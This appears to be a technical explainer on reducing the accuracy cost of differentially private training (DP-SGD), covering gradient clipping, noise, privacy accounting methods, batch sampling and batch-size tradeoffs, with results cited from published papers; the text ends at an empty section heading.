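# Reducing the accuracy cost of differentially private training (DP-SGD)

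## How DP-SGD trains a model and where accuracy is lost

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is a method for training neural networks on sensitive records, such as medical scans or typed messages, so that the finished model reveals little about any one of them. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its present form, which most private deep learning still uses. DP-SGD modifies ordinary training by limiting how much each training example can change the model and by adding random noise. Both changes usually make the model less accurate, sometimes much less. At the time of the survey *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), the best private model trained only on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, classified 32.4% of test images correctly, compared with 76.8% for the same network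 trained without privacy.

Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss on a single example is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly averages the gradients over the data and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η controls the size of the step. Averaging over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples each time. An epoch is the number of batches that adds up to one pass over the data.

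This procedure does not limit how much a single example can change the parameters. A mislabelled image, or a line of text with someone's phone number in it, can produce a very large gradient and leave traces in the trained parameters. An attacker can use these traces to test whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference) or to recover parts of the record.

### The guarantee

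Differential privacy limits what such an attacker can learn. Call two datasets neighbours if one of them is the other with a single record added. A randomised training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the distribution of trained models could not depend on the data, so training would be perfectly private but useless. At ε = 1, the presence of one record can multiply the probability of producing any given model by at most 2.7. This limit rises to about 3,000 at ε = 8 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for many applications. Above 10, they consider the formal guarantee insufficient evidence of anonymity on its own.

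The slack δ covers rare outcomes for which the factor e^ε does not hold. In the worst case, an algorithm could expose each record outright with probability δ, exposing δn of a dataset's n records on average, so practitioners choose δ well below 1/n. With the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in DP-SGD, a somewhat larger ε still holds when the stated one does not, so records are not exposed outright.

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record, the unit of privacy. If the record is one example, a person who contributed 20 examples gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests. An example-level guarantee of (ε, δ) becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for someone with k examples. Ponomareva and colleagues give the case of k = 20, where a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the user. An ε of 40 lets the probability of an output change by a factor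 of e^40, which is no meaningful protection. For text, plain DP-SGD protects one row of the batch, which holds as many tokens (word fragments) as the chosen sequence length allows. The same ε therefore covers far less of an author's writing at 32 tokens than at 128.

Two properties of differential privacy make private training practical. Any further computation on a private result is also private, as long as it does not use the data again. Several private computations on the same data are also private when combined, and a procedure called a privacy accountant can calculate their total ε and δ.

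### One step of DP-SGD

One could train as usual and add noise to the final parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because there is in general no useful, tight bound on how far one example can move those parameters, and noise sized for the worst case would wreck the model. DP-SGD makes each gradient private instead. One step computes

g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) ], and then θ ← θ − η·g̃,

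where θ stands for the parameters, gᵢ for the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ for its length, or norm. Line by line:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N examples enters independently with probability q = B/N, so the batch has B examples on average. (Many implementations shuffle the data instead, which complicates the accounting.)
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average, and this is the slowest part of DP-SGD.
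3. Clip. Scale any gradient longer than the clipping norm C down to length C, and leave the others alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B.
6. Move the parameters against the result, by the learning rate.

After T steps, the accountant computes ε from σ, q and T for a chosen δ. The clipping norm does not affect ε because the noise scales in proportion to it.

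To illustrate these operations, suppose we train a two-parameter model on a batch of three examples, with C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Gradient | Norm | Scaling factor | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| (−6, 8) | 10 | 0.1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.7, 1.2). Suppose the noise is (0.9, −0.7), a typical draw. The noisy sum is (1.6, 0.5), and dividing by three gives (0.53, 0.17). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.053, −0.017).

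Ordinary SGD would have averaged the raw gradients to (−1.23, 2.8) and moved the parameters by (0.123, −0.28), so DP-SGD moved the first parameter in the wrong direction. Clipping caused this error. Before noise was added, the clipped average was (0.23, 0.4), which already had the wrong sign in its first entry and pointed 54 degrees away from the true average. The benefit of clipping is that removing the third example now changes the sum by a vector of length 1 instead of 10, and noise of standard deviation 1 can partly hide a change of that size.

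A batch of three examples is far too small. The noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 0.33, while the clipped average has a length of only 0.46. With 3,000 examples in the same proportions and the same σ, the clipped average would not change, but the noise would be a thousand times smaller. The effect of the noise on learning therefore depends on σ/B, the noise-to-batch ratio. The larger batch would not reduce the clipping error, which would still be 54 degrees.

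### Where the accuracy goes

Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, prove a convergence bound that keeps the different losses apart. For plain DP-SGD, in the notation used above and with a small enough learning rate, it becomes

min E‖∇f‖² ≤ 4(f₀ − f*)/(ηT) + 2Lη·(dσ²C²/B² + r²/B) + (4/C²)·avg(m²).

Here f is the training loss, f₀ its starting value and f* its lowest value; d is the number of parameters; L bounds how sharply the gradient can change; r² bounds the variance of gradients between examples; and m is the mean squared norm of the examples' gradients at a given step, with m² averaged over all steps. The left side measures how close training came to a point where the loss is flat. Reaching such a point is a modest target, but there is no proof that DP-SGD reaches the best achievable loss for neural networks.

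The last term is the bias from clipping. It shrinks as C grows, while the noise term grows with C², so no choice of C makes both small. The bound is loose (its last term stays positive even when no gradient is long enough to clip), so it is more useful for showing this tradeoff than for predicting exact values. Abadi and colleagues had already described the tradeoff in words and suggested setting C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients. Bias does not average out over training, because errors in the same direction accumulate from step to step.

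The middle term combines two sources of randomness. Ordinary SGD already has the first, r²/B, which is the error from using a batch instead of the whole dataset. DP-SGD adds the second, dσ²C²/B², which is the privacy noise. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing earlier work, that the privacy noise is the larger of the two in most practical settings.

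Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a limit on how far σ can be lowered while preserving strong privacy against an attacker who sees every noisy update. For a single epoch of M shuffled batches, either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the attacker has a good test for telling neighbouring datasets apart. With 1,000 batches, the threshold is about 0.27. Below it, some test has false-positive and false-negative rates that add up to at most 0.55, compared with 1 for guessing. A million batches lower the threshold only to 0.19. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy considerably. They attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, not to DP-SGD itself. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, likewise argue that privacy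 accounting based on this assumption overstates the privacy loss when only the final model is released.

The first term of the bound falls as training goes on, and here privacy does a less obvious kind of damage: it rations the steps. Abadi and colleagues showed that σ must grow in proportion to q√(T·log(1/δ))/ε to keep a given guarantee. Multiply by C/B to get the noise in the averaged gradient, and the result is proportional to

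C·√(T·log(1/δ)) / (N·ε).

Training for four times as many steps therefore requires twice the noise, or else ε about doubles. In one of their calculations, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 100 epochs gave ε = 1.26 and 400 epochs gave ε = 2.55. More private data helps so much because the dataset size N is in the denominator. The batch size cancels only in the range their theorem covers; small batches require more noise than this expression gives.

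Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, trained image classifiers at two learning rates, one close to the best for training with noise and the other close to the best without it. They clipped gradients in every run. At the high rate, training was fast without noise but failed with it. At the low rate, the curves with and without noise looked much alike. The best rate for private training was about a tenth of the best rate without noise. Much of the damage from noise is therefore slower training. Small steps average out the noise, but the privacy budget runs out before the model has learned much. McKenna and colleagues found that even a larger compute budget sometimes barely lowers the loss unless ε or the dataset also grows.

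The total noise also grows with d, the number of parameters, because DP-SGD adds independent noise to every entry of the gradient. If each entry of the average receives noise with standard deviation s = σC/B, the squared length of the noise vector is a sum of d terms that each average s², so its length is about s√d. The clipped average has length at most C in a full batch of B examples, however big the network. With σ = 1 and B = 1,000, the noise in a network of a million parameters is about as long as the maximum length of the clipped average. At 100 million parameters, it is about ten times that maximum.

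The same √d factor appears in theoretical guarantees. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the best guarantee on excess training loss scales as √d/(εn), according to the survey by Ponomareva and colleagues. The bounds in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) also include noise terms that grow with √d or faster, separate from the clipping terms.

But the noise's length is a poor measure of the harm it does. Along any fixed direction, the noise has standard deviation s, whatever d is. If the useful gradients lie in a few directions and the loss is nearly flat in the others, most of the noise has little effect on the loss. Gradients in deep learning do tend to lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, an observation that motivates *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021). If they stay inside a fixed subspace, the error bound can depend on the subspace's dimension instead of d. *When Does Differentially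 Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) removes the dependence on d under a weaker condition, roughly that the loss becomes steadily less sensitive from one direction to the next.

Experiments on small networks are consistent with this. Abadi and colleagues widened their network and saw no drop in accuracy, and Tramèr and Boneh cut an image network from 551,000 parameters to 168,000 with only a minor effect. In language models, however, McKenna and colleagues found that the best model size under privacy is typically at least ten times smaller than without it. They held total computation fixed, and a smaller model frees computation for larger batches. Their result is therefore a sound guide to dividing a fixed compute budget, but it does not isolate the harm from dimension.

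### The 2016 baseline

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on two standard image sets. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, they used a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, they used a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. In all their main results, δ is 10⁻⁵ and the unit of privacy is one labelled image.

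| Dataset | ε | Private accuracy | Same set-up without privacy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 98.3% | 8.3 |
| MNIST | 2 | 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 |
| MNIST | 8 | 97% | 98.3% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 67% | about 80% | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 70% | about 80% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73% | about 80% | 7 |

The CIFAR-10 figures, including the 73% accuracy, slightly overstate how well DP-SGD trains a model from scratch. DP-SGD trained only the last layers, after the convolutional layers had been trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that the experimenters treated as public.

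Four years later, training from scratch still had not reached that figure. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy Tramèr and Boneh knew of for a privacy budget of about that size was 66.2%, at ε = 7.53. They reached 67.0% at ε = 3 by training a linear classifier on top of fixed image filters, which are not learned from data. They concluded that private deep learning had not yet reached its "AlexNet moment", referring to the 2012 network with which non-private vision research moved away from handcrafted features.

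### Measuring the utility gap

The utility gap is the difference in accuracy or loss between a privately trained model and a comparable model trained without privacy. Abadi and colleagues reported three non-private accuracies for CIFAR-10: about 80% for their own set-up with the borrowed layers, 86% for the same architecture trained in full, and 96.5% for the best network of the day. Their private model reached 73%, which is 7, 13 and 23.5 points lower, respectively. The utility gap is 7 points, because only the first comparison changes nothing but the privacy. The larger differences also include the accuracy lost by choosing a simple network, though someone deciding whether to use private training may care more about those.

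Accuracies from different papers are rarely comparable, most visibly because ε differs, but also because δ does. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic case in which ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private in every respect than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A single (ε, δ) pair can also greatly understate the privacy of a training run. In one DP-SGD run the paper examines, an attacker who accepts 10% false positives can correctly identify at most 61% of the training records, but the run's (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ would by itself allow 99.95%. Papers also define neighbouring datasets differently. Some replace one record with another instead of adding or removing one, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong at the same ε.

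Pretraining on public data can outweigh all of these effects. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) compiles published CIFAR-10 results in which one method reaches 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8 and another reaches 96.7% at ε = 1, a far stricter privacy guarantee. The second method started from a model pretrained on ImageNet and the first from random weights, so the 14-point gap doesn't show which private training method is better. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, plain DP-SGD scored 92.6% at ε = 2, also starting from a pretrained model.

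The unit of privacy also makes results for text models hard to compare. Ponomareva and colleagues cite two language models trained privately from scratch. BERT performed 14% worse than its non-private version at ε = 5.36, and T5 performed 34% worse at ε = 6.06. BERT lost less at a smaller ε, but its guarantee covered sequences of 128 tokens, while T5's covered sequences of 626.

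## Tighter privacy accounting and random batch selection

The ε of a training run is a proved upper bound on its privacy loss, and the true loss can be much smaller. A tighter proof lowers ε without changing the training, or allows less noise at the same ε. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) notes that reducing ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs of training on the same privacy budget.

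### From adding up ε to tracking the privacy loss

The crudest accountant simply adds: k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. Advanced composition, also called strong composition, improves on this because the losses at different steps are random and rarely all reach their maximum. For any δ′ > 0 it gives

ε_total = ε√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1), with δ_total = kδ + δ′.

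When ε is small the first term dominates, so the total grows with √k instead of k.

Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant gives ε = 1.26 for the 100-epoch run (10,000 steps) described earlier, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Advanced composition gives ε = 9.34 for the same noise and trained model.

Advanced composition is loose here because it uses a single (ε, δ) pair per step without using the shape of the noise. The moments accountant uses the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with the record and its probability without it. This loss is random because the output is random. For each positive number λ, the accountant computes ln E[exp(λ · loss)] for one step, in the worst case over neighbouring datasets, and adds these values over all steps. If the sum is A(λ), the run is (ε, δ)-private for δ = min over λ of exp(A(λ) − λε).

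Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in 2017, puts the same idea in a more general form. It measures the distance between the output distributions P and Q on two neighbouring datasets by the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

These divergences also add over steps. A total of R(α) converts back to ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), and the accountant uses the α that gives the smallest ε.

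Converting Rényi divergence to ε loses information. For example, in a run of 420 steps that uses the full dataset at every step, with σ = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each step has divergence α/(2σ²), so the total is R(α) = 0.021α. The best order is about 24, which gives ε = 1.00. A sharper conversion formula from 2020 lowers this to about 0.8. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) instead uses the exact formula for Gaussian noise, which lowers ε by roughly another 10%, or allows 495 steps instead of 420 at ε = 0.8.

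With random batches there is no such simple formula, but a computer can approximate the answer very closely. The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses at each step, so its distribution is a convolution of the single-step distributions. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, used this to build an accountant that divides the range of possible losses into a fine grid, computes the distribution for one step, and convolves it over all steps with the fast Fourier transform. If Y is the total loss, δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Y)). Such methods are called privacy-loss-distribution (PLD) accountants.

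A grid introduces rounding errors, so *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) added strict upper and lower bounds on δ. Gopi and colleagues then cut the computing time for T identical steps from about T^1.5 to about √T. In their DP-SGD test, with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, their upper and lower bounds on ε were nearly equal. The Rényi accountant gave a much larger ε, and an approximation based on the central limit theorem gave a much smaller one. Underestimating ε is the more dangerous error because the run is then less private than reported.

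Less noise leads to better models. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) trained the same advertising model under both kinds of accounting. The PLD accountant required less noise, and the model improved at every ε, with the largest gains at small ε. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) also reports that changing only the accountant clearly improves existing methods.

A Rényi accountant can sometimes give a smaller ε than a PLD accountant. Every accountant replaces the many possible pairs of neighbouring datasets with one worst-case pair of distributions. A PLD accountant needs a single pair that is worst at every ε, while a Rényi accountant needs one that is worst only at a single order α. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) shows that when batches have a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, the Rényi accountant can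 use a less pessimistic pair and gives the smaller ε in many but not all settings.

All these methods cover a single training run with fresh noise at every step. Correlated noise needs different accounting, and repeated tuning runs cause additional privacy loss.

### Why random batches protect a record

Much of the privacy in these calculations comes from the random choice of batches. Suppose one step is ε-private for the records in its batch, and each record enters with probability q. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome when a given record is not in the batch, and P₁ the probability when it is. If the dataset contains the record, the outcome has probability (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁. Since P₁ is at most e^ε·P₀, this is at most (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·P₀. With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the factor falls from 2.72 to 1.017, so the step has an effective ε of 0.017. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018)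 gives tight versions of this argument for several ways of drawing a batch.

In the example with 10,000 steps, each record enters about 100 batches. If the attacker knew which 100, the steps would together reveal as much as one Gaussian release with a noise multiplier of 4/√100 = 0.4, for which ε is about 13. If the attacker does not know, ε is the 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues calculated.

### Shuffled batches

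The calculation above assumes Poisson subsampling, in which each example enters each batch independently. Programmers tend to avoid it because the batches vary in size and fetching random examples is slow when the data do not fit in memory. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset once per epoch and cut it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues did this too, although their proof assumed independent sampling.

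*How Private Are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) examined this mismatch. As Ertan and van Dijk recount, it found that shuffling gives weaker provable privacy than Poisson subsampling, yet many programs shuffle and report the Poisson ε. Some published accuracies may therefore come from runs with too little noise for the stated guarantee. The privacy differs partly because a record appears exactly once in every epoch under shuffling, but has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given epoch under Poisson subsampling at the same average rate. Shuffling also makes the batches depend on one another, so an accountant cannot treat the steps separately. Tight accounting for shuffling is still an open problem, according to *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026).

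One remedy is truncated Poisson subsampling. The program draws a Poisson batch, then pads it with empty examples if it is too small or drops some examples if it is too large, so that every batch is the same size. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google used this method to train a language model with a billion parameters. The batches averaged about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With σ = 0.614 and 100,000 steps, a PLD accountant gave ε ≤ 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. Padding took up less than 2% of each batch, and data loading was about as fast as usual.

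That overhead is low partly because the batches are so large. The size of a Poisson batch varies by about the square root of its mean. Here that is 720 sequences, or 0.14% of the mean. For an average batch of 256, it would be 16 examples, or 6%, so a small batch needs proportionally more padding or loses a larger share of its examples.

Balls-and-bins sampling is closer to shuffling. It places each example in one randomly chosen batch per epoch. Random allocation, as *Counting on Dummies* (2026) defines it, generalises this by assigning each example to k randomly chosen steps out of t. Both methods use each example a fixed number of times, as in shuffling, but assign examples independently of one another, which makes exact accounting possible. Batch sizes vary only a little, and programs can cap them.

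*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) cites an analysis that found random allocation slightly more private than Poisson subsampling in nearly all settings, at the same noise and average batch size. The main drawback of random allocation is that its privacy loss is harder to compute, because the steps are no longer independent and the usual convolution does not apply directly. The running time of an earlier accountant grew with the square of the precision required. This computation is separate from training, so it does not slow training down.

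### How little noise can still give privacy

There is a limit to how much better proofs can lower the noise. For one epoch of M shuffled batches, Ertan and van Dijk prove a lower bound of σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M). Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows the batch sizes and the sum of the clipped gradients in each batch, excluding the target record's. Subtracting that sum leaves only noise at every step if the record is absent. If it is present, one step also contains the record's gradient, which the theorem assumes has the maximum length C.

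The attacker can then look for the largest value. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the record shifts one of the M values by 1/σ, while the largest of M values of noise alone is typically no more than about √(2 ln M). When σ is below the threshold, the shifted value tends to stand out. The same threshold holds for Poisson subsampling, but the conclusion is somewhat weaker because the record may never be sampled.

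The theorem gives only a weak lower bound on ε. For one epoch with 1,000 batches and δ = 10⁻⁸, noise below the threshold implies that ε is at least 0.96. Numerical accountants give far larger values. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is σ = 0.29, and ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25. Useful private training already uses noise well above this range, such as VaultGemma's σ of 0.614.

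The accuracy losses in their experiments also need careful reading. The theorem limits σ, but learning depends on σ/B, and larger batches can compensate for more noise. These are their CIFAR-10 results after 25 epochs with shuffled batches and noise at the threshold:

| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
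| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 |

The gap shrinks sharply as batches grow, though the largest batches also leave too few steps for the non-private model to learn well. Ertan and van Dijk chose the optimiser settings for training without noise and reused them in the private runs. Since the best learning rate for private training can be much lower, these gaps probably overstate the unavoidable loss of accuracy.

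The theorem covers a worst case, in which a record has the largest allowed gradient and the attacker knows almost everything else. It does not measure average-case leakage, and someone may learn much less about a typical record from the finished model.

### Dividing by the batch size

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in the usual proofs. Privacy accounting covers the noisy sum of gradients, but DP-SGD then divides that sum by a batch size. This division has no effect on privacy if the divisor is the same for both neighbouring datasets, but it can leak information if the divisor depends on whether the record that differs between them is present.

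The clearest case is a program that divides the noisy gradient sum by the number of examples actually drawn. Adding a record to a batch of b examples changes the divisor from b to b + 1, which shrinks the noise in every gradient entry by the same small factor. One entry reveals almost nothing about this change, but with a million-parameter model, an attacker can estimate the noise level from a million entries. The leak therefore grows with the size of the model, whereas the standard guarantee does not depend on model size.

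The analysis also covers division by the expected batch size Nq, if the program computes it from the private dataset's exact size N. Recent versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, round Nq down to a whole number. The problem then arises only when adding one record changes the rounded value, which happens at one dataset size in 200 when q = 0.005.

Wang and colleagues do not give a corrected ε for complete training runs, so there is no general factor for adjusting published results. In one comparison, at a false-negative rate of 50%, the standard analysis implies a false-positive rate above 40%, while the corrected guarantee allows one below 20%. They cite an earlier audit of Opacus that measured a privacy loss of about 2.5 on small datasets, although the accountant had calculated about 1.2. The audit found no such gap on large datasets.

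Their own audits found excess leakage in all four implementations they tested, but under conditions chosen to expose it, with a single step on datasets of four or five records. For larger datasets they rely on theory, and the weaker bound proves an actual violation only when every batch contains the whole dataset. Otherwise, it shows only that the standard proof does not apply. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance solves the problem without reducing accuracy.

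### Counting only the final model

The accountants described so far assume that the attacker sees the model after every step. Developers often release only the final model, and the noise added in later steps helps hide a record's effect on earlier steps. Last-iterate accounting tries to account for this extra protection.

The first proofs, from 2018, required the loss to be convex and smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate). With such a loss and a small enough learning rate, if two copies of a model differ because one trained on an extra record, an ordinary gradient step on the same data never moves them further apart. Each step also adds new noise that blurs the difference. Later work showed that if the parameters must also stay within a bounded region, ε stops growing after a certain number of steps, even if training continues.

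Neural networks do not have convex losses, and two nearly identical copies can drift apart during training. Liang and colleagues dropped the convexity requirement but kept smoothness, which networks with the popular ReLU unit lack because its slope jumps at zero. Without a bounded region, their privacy loss still grows with every step. With one, it levels off at a value that includes a term proportional to

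α(1 + ηL)²D² / (η²s²),

where D is the diameter of the region, L limits how fast the gradient can change, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. This term is small only if a single step's noise, ηs, is large compared with the whole region in which the parameters may move. So much noise would leave little of what the model had learned.

For now, last-iterate accounting is more promising for convex problems, such as training a linear classifier on fixed features, than for training a whole network.

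## Larger batches, longer training and the division of compute

Learning in DP-SGD depends on the noise-to-batch ratio σ/B. A better accountant reduces this ratio by lowering the noise multiplier σ, and a larger batch can reduce it by raising B. In ordinary training, a larger batch only reduces sampling error, and at a fixed number of epochs accuracy usually stays level or falls as the batch grows. In private training, a larger batch also spreads the noise over more records, because DP-SGD adds noise only once per batch. But each record then enters more batches, so σ must rise to keep the same ε. A larger batch therefore reduces σ/B only if the required σ rises more slowly than B.

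### How fast σ has to rise

When the number of steps is fixed, doubling the batch size doubles the computation. A larger batch raises the sampling rate q = B/N and reduces sampling error, but its effect on the privacy noise in the average gradient depends on how the required σ changes with q. In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) proved that as the number of steps goes to infinity, the required σ becomes proportional to q, so this noise no longer depends on the batch size. In their numerical calculations with fewer steps, σ/q fell as q rose, so a larger batch reduced the privacy noise as well as the sampling error.

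Small batches do badly because σ cannot shrink indefinitely. Even if a record enters very few batches, only the noise added to a batch hides the record's contribution to it. Räisä and colleagues conclude that privacy amplification by subsampling saves computation but does not improve accuracy. Using all the data at every step would give the best tradeoff between noise and privacy if there were enough compute to do it.

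With a fixed number of epochs, the comparison is less clear, because a larger batch leaves fewer steps. Tramèr and Boneh argued that batch size hardly matters in this case. For ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 60 epochs, they found that σ is about 13√q. One step with a batch and learning rate k times as large therefore needs √k times the σ, and it adds the same total amount of noise to the parameters as k ordinary steps. Their training curves for different batch sizes were nearly identical.

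Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, found that this equivalence does not hold for small batches. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to turn tables into sentences at ε = 3. With the number of epochs fixed, large batches and high learning rates scored best, at about 62 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. Small batches with low learning rates, the usual choice for fine-tuning without privacy, did considerably worse.

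These findings are compatible because the square-root rule holds only while σ is above roughly 2. On a dataset of 50,000 images, 13√q drops to 2 at a batch size of about 1,200. Below that batch size, the rule underestimates the noise the accountant requires.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Early private training used small batches to benefit from privacy amplification. Abadi and colleagues never sampled more than 4% of the data per batch. Dörmann, Frisk and colleagues (2021), in *Not all noise is accounted equally*, argued for larger batches. Sampling already adds noise to SGD, which can help a model generalise, but the privacy accounting doesn't include it. In a small experiment without minibatches, they added Gaussian noise to the full gradient, and the model generalised as well as one trained with ordinary SGD. They therefore proposed raising both the sampling rate q and the noise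 multiplier σ, which replaces sampling noise with Gaussian noise that does count towards privacy.

On CIFAR-10, sampling 17% of the data per step with σ = 3.12 gave 70.1% accuracy at ε = 7.42. The previous best for the same kind of network was 66.2% at ε = 7.53. Training with slightly larger batches and more noise matched that 66.2% at ε = 4.21. On MNIST, where the earlier result was already 98.1%, accuracy did not improve at the same ε. Other settings were also tuned for each result, so the batch size may not explain the whole gain.

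De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, isolated the effect of batch size better. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised a 40-layer network's accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images from 66.3% to 70.0% at ε = 8. In a 16-layer network, increasing it from 256 to 16,384 raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points when they retuned the learning rate and σ for each batch size.

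At a given ε and batch size, more steps require more noise at every step, so there is a best number of steps even with unlimited computing time. They found that for a batch of 4,096 it was about 2,500 steps, or roughly 230 epochs, with σ near 3. Accuracy on the training images peaked at the same point, so overfitting did not cause the drop in accuracy beyond it. Without privacy, more steps almost always improve training accuracy.

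De and colleagues found that when batches were small, increasing the batch size lowered the best number of steps and left the best number of epochs about the same. For large batches, the best number of steps levelled off, so the number of epochs had to rise in proportion to the batch size. The best learning rate stopped rising at about the same batch size as the steps levelled off. Increasing the batch size further still improves accuracy but needs proportionally more computation. De and colleagues suggested a batch size of about 2,048 for this dataset and network when computing time is short.

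### Testing settings at a fraction of the cost

Large batches make tuning expensive. De and colleagues' private ImageNet run took four days on 32 of Nvidia's A100 processors, and finding good settings takes many runs. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, reduced the cost by separating the effect of noise on learning from its effect on privacy. With T steps, define

κ² = q²T/(2σ²).

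When σ is above about 2, they found that the privacy budget depends almost entirely on κ:

ε ≈ κ² + 2κ√(ln(1/δ)).

Doubling the batch and taking a quarter of the steps therefore leaves ε almost unchanged. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with B = 32,768, T = 18,000, σ = 2.5 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, the formula gives an ε of about 8.2, and the accountant gives 8.00.

Below σ = 2, the approximation fails and ε rises steeply as σ decreases. Sander and colleagues call this the privacy wall and put it near σ = 0.5 for a meaningful guarantee. If σ is under 2, doubling both B and σ greatly improves privacy with little or no loss of accuracy. If σ is over 4, halving both saves half the computation and hardly changes ε.

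Learning depends mainly on the ratio of noise to batch size, so small-batch runs can be used to tune large-batch training. Trial runs for B = 16,384 and σ = 2.5 used B = 128 and σ of about 0.02 for the same number of steps. This adds the same noise to the averaged gradient but takes 128 times less compute, so each trial finishes in less than a day on a single processor. The trial models have no useful privacy, but the best settings carry over to one full run at B = 16,384 and σ = 2.5.

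"TAN Without a Burn" first reproduced De and colleagues' ImageNet model, reaching 30.2% accuracy compared with 32.4% in the original paper. Settings found in trials that needed little compute raised this to 36.1% at ε = 8. More trials suggested using fewer steps with larger batches. Cutting the steps from 72,000 to 18,000 and doubling the batch size from 16,384 to 32,768 raised accuracy to 39.2%, with half as many examples processed. The same kind of network reaches 76.8% without privacy, more than 37 points higher. The reported ε also excludes the privacy loss from the trials, which used the private data with almost no noise. Running the trials on a similar public dataset avoids this problem.

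In the same experiments, Sander and colleagues varied the amount of CIFAR-10 training data while keeping the batch size, σ and number of steps fixed. Doubling the data from 25,000 to 50,000 images raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.0% and roughly halved ε, from 13.7 to 7.1.

### Clipping without storing every gradient

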